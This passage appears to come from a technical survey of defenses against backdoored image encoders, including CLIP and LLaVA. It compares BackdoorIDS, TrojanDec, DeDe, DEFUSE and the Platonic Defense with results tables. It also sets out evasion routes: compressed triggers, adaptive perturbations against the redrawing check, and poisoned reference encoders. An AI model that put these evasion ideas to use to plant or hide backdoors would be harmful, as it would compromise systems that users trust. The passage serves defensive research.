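$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}, \qquad d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding at step $i$, $k = 5$, and $r$ is the radius that DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm from the density filter, uses on the whole sequence. An embedding is a core point if at least five embeddings, including itself, are within $r$ of it. Core points within $r$ of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other embedding within $r$ of a core point joins that point's cluster. The remaining embeddings are noise. A cluster can therefore be long, provided it has no gap wider than $r$.

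Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean picture are 0.002 apart on average. With $s = 5$, the radius is 0.01. If each later step also moves the embedding by 0.002, the whole sequence forms one cluster, even though its ends are far apart. For a triggered picture, the first five embeddings might be only 0.0002 apart, which gives a radius of 0.001. A jump of 0.3 halfway through then splits the sequence into separate clusters. BackdoorIDS flags any picture whose embeddings form more than one cluster.

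After the jump, the embeddings in this example would again move in steps of about 0.002, which is larger than the radius, so DBSCAN would label them as noise instead of a second cluster. Huang and colleagues count distinct labels, and the usual implementations of DBSCAN give noise its own label, so their method would presumably still flag the input. But a single stray embedding would then also be enough to flag a clean image.

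### Results and the cost of false alarms

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks that tamper with the weights, and put triggers on 5% of the test pictures. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with an optimised patch. BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack, uses faint noise and was tested here on LLaVA, a system that describes pictures in words. The last two columns give the values before and after the defense. A flagged clean picture counts as an error.

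| Attack | Encoder and test data | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, SVHN | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5%, 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34, GTSRB | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6%, 6.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT, ImageNet | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0%, 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |
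| BadVision | LLaVA, COCO captions | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0%, 3.0% | 85.3, 68.7 (caption score) |

BackdoorIDS found more triggered pictures in every test than DeDe or PatchProcessing, a relative of STRIP that drops and shuffles parts of the picture and checks whether the predicted label changes. The misses on DRUPE are also less serious than they look. Only 49% of the missed pictures actually activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of the ones it caught. (The counts given for DRUPE imply a false-alarm rate of 17.8% and a clean accuracy of about 64%, so the 19.2% and 56.0% in the table may be wrong.)

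False alarms are a serious problem for everyday use. In the BadEncoder test, BackdoorIDS flagged about 1,247 triggered pictures and 4,298 clean ones, so 22% of its alarms were correct. If only one picture in 1,000 carried a trigger, about one alarm in 180 would be correct. Having a person check the flagged pictures would reduce the accuracy loss shown in the table, but that person would have to look at more than a sixth of all pictures.

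Different settings can reduce false alarms. With an 8-by-8 grid, the false-alarm rate on CLIP's vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, while the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. Huang and colleagues think that larger cells make the embeddings of clean pictures more stable. A simpler explanation is that the first four masks cover 6% of the picture instead of 1.6%, so the first five embeddings are farther apart and the radius is larger. Raising $s$ also lowers both rates, and the false-alarm rate falls faster at first.

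The right value of $s$ depends on the encoder. Huang and colleagues experimented and chose 5 for the ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. Once $s$ is set, the detector needs no pictures other than the one being tested, but a user with an unfamiliar encoder would need some clean pictures to see how often a given value causes false alarms.

The random order hardly affects the overall rates. In ten runs against BadEncoder, the false-alarm rate stayed between 17.3% and 17.8%. The paper doesn't report whether each run flagged the same clean pictures. If the runs flagged different ones, a user could test each picture several times and use the majority result. This would multiply the running time, which was 0.03 seconds per picture for BadEncoder, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA.

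On CLIP's vision transformer, BackdoorIDS could no longer recognise BadCLIP's triggered images when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail. With BadEncoder, detection fell only slightly at a quality of 20, and the trigger stopped working. An attacker could therefore try to evade detection by submitting heavily compressed images, but only with a trigger that survives the compression.

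### Sliding one square across the picture

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) masks only one square of the picture at a time. It is designed for patch triggers and for users who can send pictures to the encoder and receive embeddings, but know nothing else about it. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the square is 15 pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time, which gives $18 \times 18 = 324$ masked copies. Each square has random colours, so an attacker can't prepare a trigger that looks like the mask.

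TrojanDec computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and the original's. In an example with a triggered picture, most similarities were above 0.9 when the square covered less than a quarter of the trigger, and below 0.7 when it covered more. If a 10-pixel trigger is in a corner, the square covers at least a quarter of it in 48 of the 324 copies. The similarities should therefore form two groups for a triggered picture and one for a clean picture.

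To choose between one group and two, TrojanDec uses the gap statistic, which compares the similarities with random numbers:

$$G(K) = \overline{\log R_K} - \log W_K$$

$W_K$ is the spread within the groups after k-means divides the similarities into $K$ groups. $R_K$ is the same quantity for a set of numbers drawn from a uniform distribution, and the bar stands for the average over several such sets. Because the test uses these sets for comparison, it needs no clean pictures. It treats the picture as clean if $G(1) \ge G(2) - s'_2$, where $s'_2$ allows for random variation among the sets.

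If spread is measured as the sum of squared distances from the group means, splitting evenly distributed numbers into two halves reduces it to a quarter. TrojanDec therefore flags a picture when splitting its similarities into two groups reduces their spread clearly further than that. Suppose 48 similarities average 0.55, the other 276 average 0.95, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.05. Splitting them reduces the spread to about a ninth, so TrojanDec flags the picture.

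The outcome depends only on the relative sizes of the differences between the similarities. If all the differences in this example were a tenth as large, $W_1$ and $W_2$ would shrink by the same factor and TrojanDec would still flag the picture. TrojanDec can therefore flag a picture because of a small effect if that effect clearly separates the copies into groups.

### Filling in the hole

TrojanDec also tries to recover the flagged picture. It takes the masked copy whose embedding is least like the original's, because the square in that copy probably covers the whole trigger. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, then fills in the covered area. At each step $t$, the model estimates the finished picture, $x_{0|t}$, and TrojanDec puts the known pixels back:

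$$\hat{x}_{0|t} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot x_{0|t}$$

The mask $m$ is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, so the model only invents what the square covered.

The next table shows results for encoders that Liu and colleagues attacked with BadEncoder. EuroSAT is a collection of landscape pictures. The last two columns again give the values before and after the defense.

| Pretraining data, test data | Triggered pictures missed | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
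|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 100%, 1.4% | 73.8%, 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.0% | 0.1% | 100%, 18.9% | 60.3%, 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, EuroSAT | 1.1% | 0.3% | 100%, 1.1% | 75.6%, 75.4% |
| ImageNet, GTSRB | 0.9% | 3.2% | 99.8%, 9.2% | 47.4%, 45.8% |
| CLIP data, ImageNet-100 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 96.4%, 2.5% | 85.9%, 85.8% |

A clean encoder scored 23.4% on SVHN, so the 18.9% there does not indicate a surviving backdoor. TrojanDec took 1.9 milliseconds per picture. Nobody has compared it directly with BackdoorIDS, but both papers tested BadEncoder on a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the test data and a 10-pixel trigger. TrojanDec wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures, and BackdoorIDS wrongly flagged 17.4%. For patch triggers on small pictures, TrojanDec looks like the better choice.

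The masking method also worked on poisoned encoders. Against the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, it missed none of the triggered pictures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Against CorruptEncoder, it missed 1.3% and had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. However, the patch attack succeeded 89.7% of the time in this test, far more often than in most others, and a weaker backdoor may not separate the similarities of triggered and clean pictures as clearly.

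The evidence that restoration works is weaker than the evidence for detection. When Liu and colleagues moved the trigger to a random place in each EuroSAT test picture, the detector missed only 3.1% of the triggered pictures, but the attack still succeeded 21.0% of the time after restoration, compared with 3.5% for a clean encoder. Many pictures must therefore have kept the attacker's label even after TrojanDec flagged and restored them.

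Liu and colleagues also report that restoration raised accuracy on SVHN from 37.8% to 60.2%. The 60.2% matches the accuracy on clean pictures in their main results, but TrojanDec restored only about 0.1% of those, too few to raise accuracy by 22 points. The two figures probably describe different sets of pictures, so it is unclear how often a restored picture gets its correct label.

TrojanDec's settings for large pictures could make it miss a trigger in the centre. On 224-by-224-pixel pictures, the masking square is 150 pixels wide and moves in steps of 10, which gives 64 copies. In every copy, the square covers the same central area, 80 pixels wide. BadCLIP's trigger is 32 pixels wide and sits in the centre, so no copy would show any of it. The similarities would then have no high group, and TrojanDec would probably pass the picture as clean. Liu and colleagues found that detection gets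 worse when the square is too large, for much the same reason. A smaller square would avoid the problem but would require more copies.

### A clean picture with one small object

Both detectors assume that the meaning of a clean image is spread across it. In a photograph of a small bird against an empty sky, the bird might fill only four of the 256 cells in BackdoorIDS's grid. The first four masks then all miss the bird about 94% of the time. When they do, the first five embeddings are nearly identical, so the radius is tiny. The embedding jumps once the masks reach the bird, and BackdoorIDS mistakes the bird for a patch trigger.

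TrojanDec has the same problem if the bird is near a corner. Only a minority of the squares cover the bird, which can produce two groups of similarities, and the gap statistic does not account for how far apart the groups are. TrojanDec's highest false-alarm rate, 4.2%, came from ImageNet-100 photographs, while many of its other test pictures show one subject that fills much of the frame. BackdoorIDS also raised more false alarms on ImageNet than on house numbers or traffic signs. Both results fit this explanation, but the encoders and settings also differed, and neither paper reports false alarms by object size.

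The masks themselves can also cause a jump. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how blacked-out pixels distort the predictions of convolutional networks, which cannot leave out part of an image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a ResNet-50 classifies a partly masked image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of the masked squares. BackdoorIDS scatters its masks in a similar way, so a clean image's embedding could move from "flatworm" to "crossword" partway through the masking sequence.

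A vision transformer splits an image into patches, and a user can drop patches instead of covering them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that transformers still classify correctly after patches are dropped, but that a ResNet-50 misclassifies when the patches are covered. BackdoorIDS covers pixels for both kinds of network, and its false-alarm rates on CLIP were similar, at 28.4% for the ResNet and 25.8% for the transformer. Dropping patches might lower the transformer's rate, but would require access to the encoder's internals.

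### A faint trigger over the whole picture

The BadVision result shows that BackdoorIDS can detect a spread trigger, at least on the 100 triggered pictures tested. But the BadVision attacker trained the encoder directly to give triggered pictures the target's embedding, whereas CTRL only poisons the pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that attacks like CTRL work best when the embedding keeps some of the picture's ordinary content.

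In their simplified model of CTRL, a triggered embedding mixes the trigger and the picture. If each contributes half, replacing all the ordinary content would lower the embedding's similarity to the original from 1 to 0.5. Covering ordinary content would therefore move the embedding immediately, much as it does for a clean picture. The first five embeddings would not be unusually close together, and there might be no sharp jump when the trigger fails.

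STRIP, which also relies on the trigger dominating the prediction, found almost none of CTRL's triggered pictures. In *IPBA*, no STRIP threshold separated clean pictures from ones with a barely visible trigger. BackdoorIDS might do better because it looks for a sudden change instead of a stable prediction, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on CTRL. The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues includes CTRL but neither masking detector.

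TrojanDec is less likely to detect a spread trigger, because its 15-pixel square covers the same 22% of the trigger wherever it lies. Every position leaves most of the trigger visible, so the trigger should not split the similarities into two groups. Liu and colleagues leave such triggers to future work. They tried planting a backdoor with a trigger blended into the whole image, but judged the attack unsuccessful because it worked poorly on two of three datasets. On the third, EuroSAT, it succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy was only 2.4 points below a clean encoder's, but they give no detection rate for that case.

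## Checking whether an embedding still describes its image

The masking detectors test how an embedding changes when they hide parts of the image. A user can also check whether the embedding still describes the image. A working trigger gives a photograph of a cat an embedding that belongs to the target class, such as "airplane". The photograph still shows a cat, so comparing it with its embedding should expose the mismatch.

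This premise doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, so it should hold for both patch and spread triggers. But it does require the trigger to move the embedding well away from the image's content. If the trigger only moves the embedding from one dog breed to another, the embedding still describes most of the image correctly.

An image and its embedding can't be compared directly. DeDe turns the embedding back into pixels, while DEFUSE generates a new image from it and compares that image's content with the original's. The Platonic Defense compares the embedding with other encoders' embeddings of the same image.

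### Turning the embedding back into pixels

DeDe, which Hou and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, trains a decoder, a network that maps embeddings back to pictures. An embedding keeps too little detail to rebuild a picture exactly, so the decoder also receives a few small patches of the original, which carry information about colour and texture. Training lowers the squared error between the picture $x$ and its reconstruction:

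$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|\,x - h_d\big(f(x),\, h_e(M_\alpha \odot x)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The suspect encoder $f$ stays fixed. The mask $M_\alpha$ hides a fraction $\alpha$ of the image, $h_e$ encodes the visible patches, and $h_d$ is the decoder.

DeDe hides 90% of the picture during training and 99% during testing, which forces the decoder to rely on the embedding. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so the decoder receives about six of them during training and at most one during testing. DeDe flags a picture if the decoder's error on it exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

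The decoder can learn from public unlabelled images, or from part of the pretraining data even if slightly less than 1% of it is poisoned. It learns to associate airplane embeddings with airplanes because they go together in most of these images. Training on 50,000 small images took a little over an hour on one graphics card.

Hou and colleagues compared DeDe with ASSET, which needs trusted pictures. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing).

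| Attack | ASSET | DeDe, decoder trained on the attacker's dataset | DeDe, decoder trained on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 0.858 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Patch with altered captions (CLIP) | 0.555 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.798 |

Using unrelated pictures from STL-10 made a large difference only for BadCLIP.

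The detection and false-alarm rates are harder to interpret. They were 93.1% and 6.9% for BadEncoder, and they add up to about 100% for every attack in the middle column. This happens when half the test pictures carry a trigger, as they did here, and the detector flags exactly half of the test set. A user doesn't know in advance what share of pictures carry a trigger, so these rates don't show how well the 1.5 rule works.

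The reconstructions don't quite match the premise either. For DRUPE, the decoder did not draw the target class. All its reconstructions of triggered pictures contained the trigger, and for the caption attack on CLIP they were also missing a grid of pixels. The large error may therefore come from embeddings that the decoder can't interpret, rather than from the decoder drawing an airplane in place of a cat. A stricter test would use an attack that produces ordinary airplane embeddings.

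CTRL also required changes to the method. Hou and colleagues found that its triggered embeddings lay outside the normal range, so they filled that region with embeddings of random noise and hid only 75% of each picture during training. A user who doesn't know the attack would not know to make these changes.

### Redrawing the picture with an image generator

DEFUSE replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public diffusion model that normally draws pictures from written prompts. Chen and colleagues give it the embedding instead of a prompt. A linear layer $W$ turns the embedding into four vectors of the kind the model uses for words. They train this layer together with most of the parts that connect the prompt to the picture, and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. The training loss is the usual one for diffusion models:

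$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\, t,\, f(x)W\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps of added noise, $\epsilon$ is that noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. To redraw a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 30 steps, guided by the embedding and given no patches of the original.

The generator can already draw realistic pictures, so it only has to learn which embedding goes with which content. In the tests on CLIP, the target was "banana", and a triggered photograph of something else should come back as a banana or as something meaningless. DEFUSE compares the original $x$ with the redrawing $\hat{x}$ by using a reference encoder $\phi$:

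$$s(x) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(\hat{x})\|}$$

The reference is DINOv2, a large public self-supervised encoder. A low similarity means the embedding no longer describes the image, and by default DEFUSE flags any image that scores below 0.1.

The comparison between an image and the version redrawn from its embedding has to ignore small differences, because the embedding discards most of the layout. A redrawn dog may face the other way or stand on different grass, so most pixels can differ even when the embedding describes the image correctly.

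Pixel error also depends on the picture itself. Chen and colleagues redrew 150,000 web photographs and found that simple statistics such as texture and contrast explained 50% of the variation in pixel error, but only 7% of the variation in DINOv2 similarity. A detector based on pixel error would therefore tend to flag busy pictures. The table shows how well each measure separated triggered pictures from clean ones, again as the area under the ROC curve.

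| Measure | Altered captions (CLIP) | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
| Similarity between the picture and a caption of its redrawing, or the reverse | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| Similarity in a supervised vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Similarity in DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

They add a mathematical argument that distances become uninformative in high dimensions. The length of a vector of $n$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution is close to $\sqrt{n}$, typically varying by about 1.3% for the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32-pixel picture and by 0.2% for the 150,528 values at 224 by 224 pixels. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the measurements are better evidence than this argument.

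DINOv2 similarity has its own bias against some clean images. Those with the lowest scores tended to show crowded scenes, several objects or text, so they are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

### Seven attacks and a disputed comparison

Chen and colleagues tested DEFUSE, DeDe and DBCL on seven attacks. DBCL looks for unusual local density among the embeddings. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average a detector's precision over all thresholds. The poor detectors' precision of about 50% implies that half of the test pictures carried a trigger, so guessing would score about 0.5. The last column is calculated from DEFUSE's recall and precision, assuming that half of the pictures carried a trigger.

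| Attack | Attack success rate | DBCL | DeDe | DEFUSE | Triggered pictures DEFUSE found | Clean pictures DEFUSE flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack on one class | 51.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 85.2% | 20% |
| CTRL | 63.6% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 75.5% | 23% |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 86.8% | 20% |
| Altered captions (CLIP) | 95.2% | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 98.0% | 8% |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 93.4% | 17% |
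| DRUPE | 99.8% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 80.2% | 14% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 92.2% | 19% |

DEFUSE is the only one of the three that works on every attack, including BLTO, which resists several other defenses. In the first row, DEFUSE detected far more triggered images than the attack pushed into the target class, probably because the trigger distorts many embeddings without moving them all the way to the target.

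The false-alarm rates are about as high as those of BackdoorIDS, so most alarms would again be wrong if triggered pictures were rare. Each check also requires generating a picture with a large model, although 20 generation steps worked as well as 30.

The generator doesn't have to be trained on images like those it will check. With a generator adapted only on ImageNet, the area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for chest X-rays, 0.98 for photographs of skin lesions, and 0.95 and 0.96 for two collections of aerial images.

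In Chen and colleagues' re-run, DeDe's scores are close to chance for four of the seven attacks, far below its original results. They attribute the drop to image size. They used 224-by-224-pixel images and state that the original work used 64 by 64, where pixel errors are more reliable. But Hou and colleagues give the original sizes as 32 by 32 for the contrastive encoders and 224 by 224 for CLIP. On CLIP with altered captions, DeDe scored 1.0 in the original test and 0.59 in the re-run (on a different scale), so image size alone can't explain the gap.

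The type of picture may matter more. The downstream datasets Hou and colleagues used with CLIP consist of small pictures, and the CLIP examples in their appendix are small pictures enlarged to 224 pixels. Such pictures have little fine detail, so they should be easier to reconstruct than the ImageNet photographs in the re-run. Both papers' results may be correct for the pictures they used, in which case DeDe is of little use for ordinary photographs.

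DeDe can also be less reliable on small pictures. Chen and colleagues tested it on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs with triggers of different sizes. With a 4-pixel trigger, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but the area under DeDe's ROC curve fell to 0.824. They think the visible patches give the decoder enough information to reconstruct the original picture with little use of the embedding, even when the embedding is wrong.

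### Filtering data and repairing pictures

DEFUSE can also search a training set for poisoned pictures, but this is harder because poisoned pictures are rare. In the test that included PatchSearch, 1% of the data was poisoned and at most 10% could be discarded. DEFUSE's usual threshold would have exceeded that limit in the patch attack by flagging about 20% of the clean pictures. With a stricter threshold, it found only 43.8% of the poison, and retraining lowered the attack's success rate from 51.2% to 49.1%. For altered captions, however, DEFUSE found 92.6% of the poison, and the success rate fell to zero.

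Adding PatchSearch's classifier raised recall to at least 99.8% for all four attacks in this test, and the attacks then succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The classifier again had 10,000 clean pictures to learn from.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair triggered pictures. They started the generator from a partly noised version of each picture instead of from pure noise, then gave the encoder the redrawn picture.

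| Attack on CLIP | Attack success rate before and after | Accuracy on triggered pictures before and after | Clean accuracy without a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered captions | 95.2%, 8.0% | 0.0%, 22.0% | 62.9% |
| BadCLIP | 88.9%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 28.4% | 60.1% |

The redrawing usually stops the attack, but most of the repaired pictures still get a wrong label. One likely reason is that the backdoored embedding guides the redrawing. For example, if the original shows a cat and its embedding describes a banana, the redrawing combines the cat's outline from the partly noised original with features of a banana, and the result may resemble neither. For most uses, rejecting the picture would be safer than trusting the repaired version.

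### An attacker who knows about the redrawing

An attacker who knows the whole system can add a faint perturbation $\delta$ to a triggered image to make the redrawing match. Chen and colleagues searched for the perturbation that most increases the DINOv2 similarity while changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The attack lowered the test's area under the ROC curve to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images before the test raised it to 0.90.

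The search in this experiment only maximised similarity and did not try to keep the picture's embedding near the target. Some disturbances may therefore have evaded the detector by disabling the backdoor, which makes the picture harmless. The experiment also did not test a stronger attacker who plans for the random noise, for example by averaging over many noise samples while searching for a disturbance that survives it.

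Poisoning the generator's training data seems less promising. Detection hardly changed when Chen and colleagues added up to 30,000 triggered pictures, about 3.3% of the training data. The generator could in principle learn from these pictures to turn a triggered embedding back into the original scene, but the researchers think what it has already learned about natural pictures prevents this.

### Asking several encoders about the same picture

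The Platonic Defense, which Chen and colleagues (the group behind DEFUSE) published in June 2026, does not generate any images. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even if they were trained separately. Two encoders may use completely different numbers for a picture of a cat, but they tend to place it close to the same other pictures.

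Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement of this kind among eight trained models, while untrained networks with the same architectures showed almost none. If good encoders normally agree, a disagreement about one picture suggests that a trigger has affected one of the encoders.

The defender runs the picture through the suspect encoder and $K$ reference encoders. The main tests used two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, which learned from captioned pictures as CLIP did. Small networks convert all the embeddings to the same length, and a transformer then lets them influence one another, giving the vectors $h_s$ for the suspect encoder and $h_{r_1}, \dots, h_{r_K}$ for the references. The energy $E$ measures how badly they fit together:

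$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_{r_k}) + \beta$$

Training sets the constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$. When the encoders agree, the cosines are high and the energy is low.

Learning this function takes neither labels nor triggered pictures. A matched example contains the embeddings of one clean picture from all the encoders. For a mismatched example, the defender swaps in embeddings from other pictures, so the suspect encoder may describe a dog while the references describe a bus. Training lowers the loss

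$$L = -\log \sigma(-E) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1 - \sigma(-E_m)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $E$ is the energy of the matched example and $E_1, \dots, E_M$ are those of $M$ mismatched ones. The function $\sigma(-E)$ acts as the probability that the embeddings belong together. An energy of −3 gives 95%, and an energy of 3 gives 5%. The defender then treats pictures with high energy as suspicious.

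### A guarantee about random mismatches

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal energy function separates the two kinds of example. Let $Z_s$ be the suspect encoder's embedding and $Z_r$ the references' embeddings together. Apart from a term that depends only on the references, the ideal energy is $E^\star = -\log p(z_s \mid z_r)$, which is high when the suspect embedding is unlikely given the references. Their first proposition states that

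$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] = I(Z_s; Z_r) + \mathbb{E}_{Z_r}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s \,\|\, P_{s \mid r})\big] \;\ge\; I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the suspect embedding and the references. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of suspect embeddings for a given image differs from their overall distribution. It is never negative, so the average gap is at least $I$.

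Suppose there are ten equally common classes and an embedding reveals only the class. For a given picture, the references assign a probability of 91% to the right class and 1% to each of the others. The average energy is 0.50 for matched examples and 4.15 for mismatched ones, a gap of 3.65. The mutual information is 1.80, well below the gap, so the inequality holds.

The proof covers only the average energy over random mismatches. It doesn't limit how low the energy can be for a triggered picture, because the attacker chooses the target, which may resemble the picture. In the example, a triggered ship that the suspect encoder embeds as a truck has an energy of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. If the picture shows a bus and the references give "truck" a probability of 20%, the energy is only $-\ln 0.2 = 1.6$.

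A triggered embedding may also be unlike any clean embedding. BadEncoder can gather triggered pictures in a separate region of the embedding space, where the energy function had no training examples. CTRL's embeddings can mix the trigger with the picture's real content, so they may still fit the references fairly well. The proof covers neither case, so only experiments can support the assumption that triggered pictures, like random mismatches, have high energy.

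A second proposition turns the average gap into a limit on errors. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the chance of each kind of error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap and $\kappa$ describes how widely the energies vary within each group. To guarantee an error rate of 1%, the gap must be about six times $\kappa$. Chen and colleagues note that if the energy always lies in a fixed range, half the width of that range can serve as $\kappa$. But the gap can't be wider than the range, so the limit is then never below $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. The proposition becomes useful only if the energies vary much less than that, which has to be measured.

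The experiments suggest that triggered pictures are harder to detect than random mismatches. For two of the attacks, Chen and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve of 0.9999 and 0.9988 alongside the energy gap, and these figures probably refer to random mismatches. On triggered pictures, the average over seven attacks was lower but still good, at 0.94.

The attacks were also unusually strong, succeeding 99.2% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues planted them by further training a finished encoder with an explicit loss on the triggered embeddings, even for attacks that originally only poisoned data. Backdoors from ordinary poisoning are often weaker and may leave more of the picture's content in the embedding. The premise is least secure for those backdoors, which these tests don't cover.

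### Rebuilding the embedding from the references

A second version of the Platonic Defense repairs the embedding. The defender adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to a clean embedding $z_s$ and trains a network $D$ to recover the original with help from the references:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\|D(z_s + \sigma\epsilon,\; z_r,\; \sigma) - z_s\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda(\sigma)$ balances the noise levels. For a noisy embedding $\tilde{z}$, the direction $(D - \tilde{z})/\sigma^2$ points toward embeddings that are more likely given the references. The repair takes 20 steps along such directions, much as a diffusion model gradually turns noise into a picture. If the suspect encoder's embedding indicates a banana but the references indicate a cat, the repair should produce the embedding that the suspect encoder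 would normally give a cat.

Across the seven attacks on encoders trained without captions, this lowered the average success rate from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean pictures was 77.5%. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero, and accuracy was 54.8% on triggered pictures and 64.0% on clean ones. DEFUSE's redrawings were far less accurate, although the two experiments used different set-ups.

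Repair worked less well against Noisy Alignment, which still had a success rate of 18.2% afterwards, with 45.8% accuracy on triggered pictures. Training one network for both detection and repair improved these figures to 4.2% and 59.6%, but slightly lowered accuracy for one of the CLIP attacks.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair embeddings with DeDe's decoder by adjusting each embedding until its reconstruction matched the picture. Against BadEncoder, one setting lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 22.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 47.4%. Accuracy on triggered pictures did not exceed 0.2% in any setting. The decoder's error can move an embedding away from the target, but it doesn't show where the right embedding is, as the references do.

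### When the reference encoders are poisoned too

Chen and colleagues tested how much the repair depends on trustworthy references by repeating it with four references, some of them compromised by the attacker. The four included AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict images piece by piece, and VLM2Vec, which takes its embeddings from a large vision-language model.

| Compromised references | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Attack success rate |
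|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 or VLM2Vec | 58.9–59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0.0–0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 67.9–96.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Compromising the SigLIP2 reference alone did more damage than compromising the other three together, so a defender can't assume that a majority of clean references is enough.

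Accuracy on clean pictures was within one percentage point of accuracy on triggered pictures in every case, even when both were close to zero. This is odd, because a backdoored reference should work normally on clean pictures. Perhaps the compromised references processed triggered pictures in both measurements. If so, the repair rebuilt the embedding almost entirely from the references and made almost no use of the suspect encoder's own embedding.

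A user with several trusted encoders who is starting a new project could avoid the problem by training a classifier on one of them, such as DINOv2. Repairing the suspect encoder makes more sense for a user whose existing classifiers only work with its embeddings and would be expensive to replace.

References can also share a backdoor even if nobody targets the defense. Encoders from different companies may have been trained on the same scraped pictures. If an attacker's pictures were among them, the suspect encoder and the references could all embed a cat picture containing the trigger near pictures of bananas, and the energy would be low because they agree. DEFUSE has the same weakness, with DINOv2 as its only reference. If DINOv2 had the same backdoor, it would give the triggered cat picture a banana embedding, which would match the banana in the redrawing. DeDe avoids this risk because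 it compares the reconstruction with the picture's own pixels.

A reference with an unrelated backdoor should do much less harm, since the attacker's trigger would not activate it. Choosing references with different training data therefore matters more than adding more of them. Chen and colleagues tested compromised references only for repair, so it is unknown how many the detector could tolerate.

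## Attacks designed to break the defenders' premises

CTRL passes DECREE's scan, but Li and colleagues did not design it to, since they published it in 2022, a year before DECREE appeared. It is therefore not an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defense works and changes the attack to get past it.

If an attack passes a defense by luck, the defense's premise doesn't hold for every backdoor, but a small change to the defense may be enough to catch it. If an attacker optimises against the defense and still fails, that is much better evidence that the defense works. Of the four main attacks below, only DRUPE was clearly designed to break a defense's premise. BLTO and Noisy Alignment adapt to the victim's training, while INACTIVE adapts mainly to the random alterations in that training and to human inspection.

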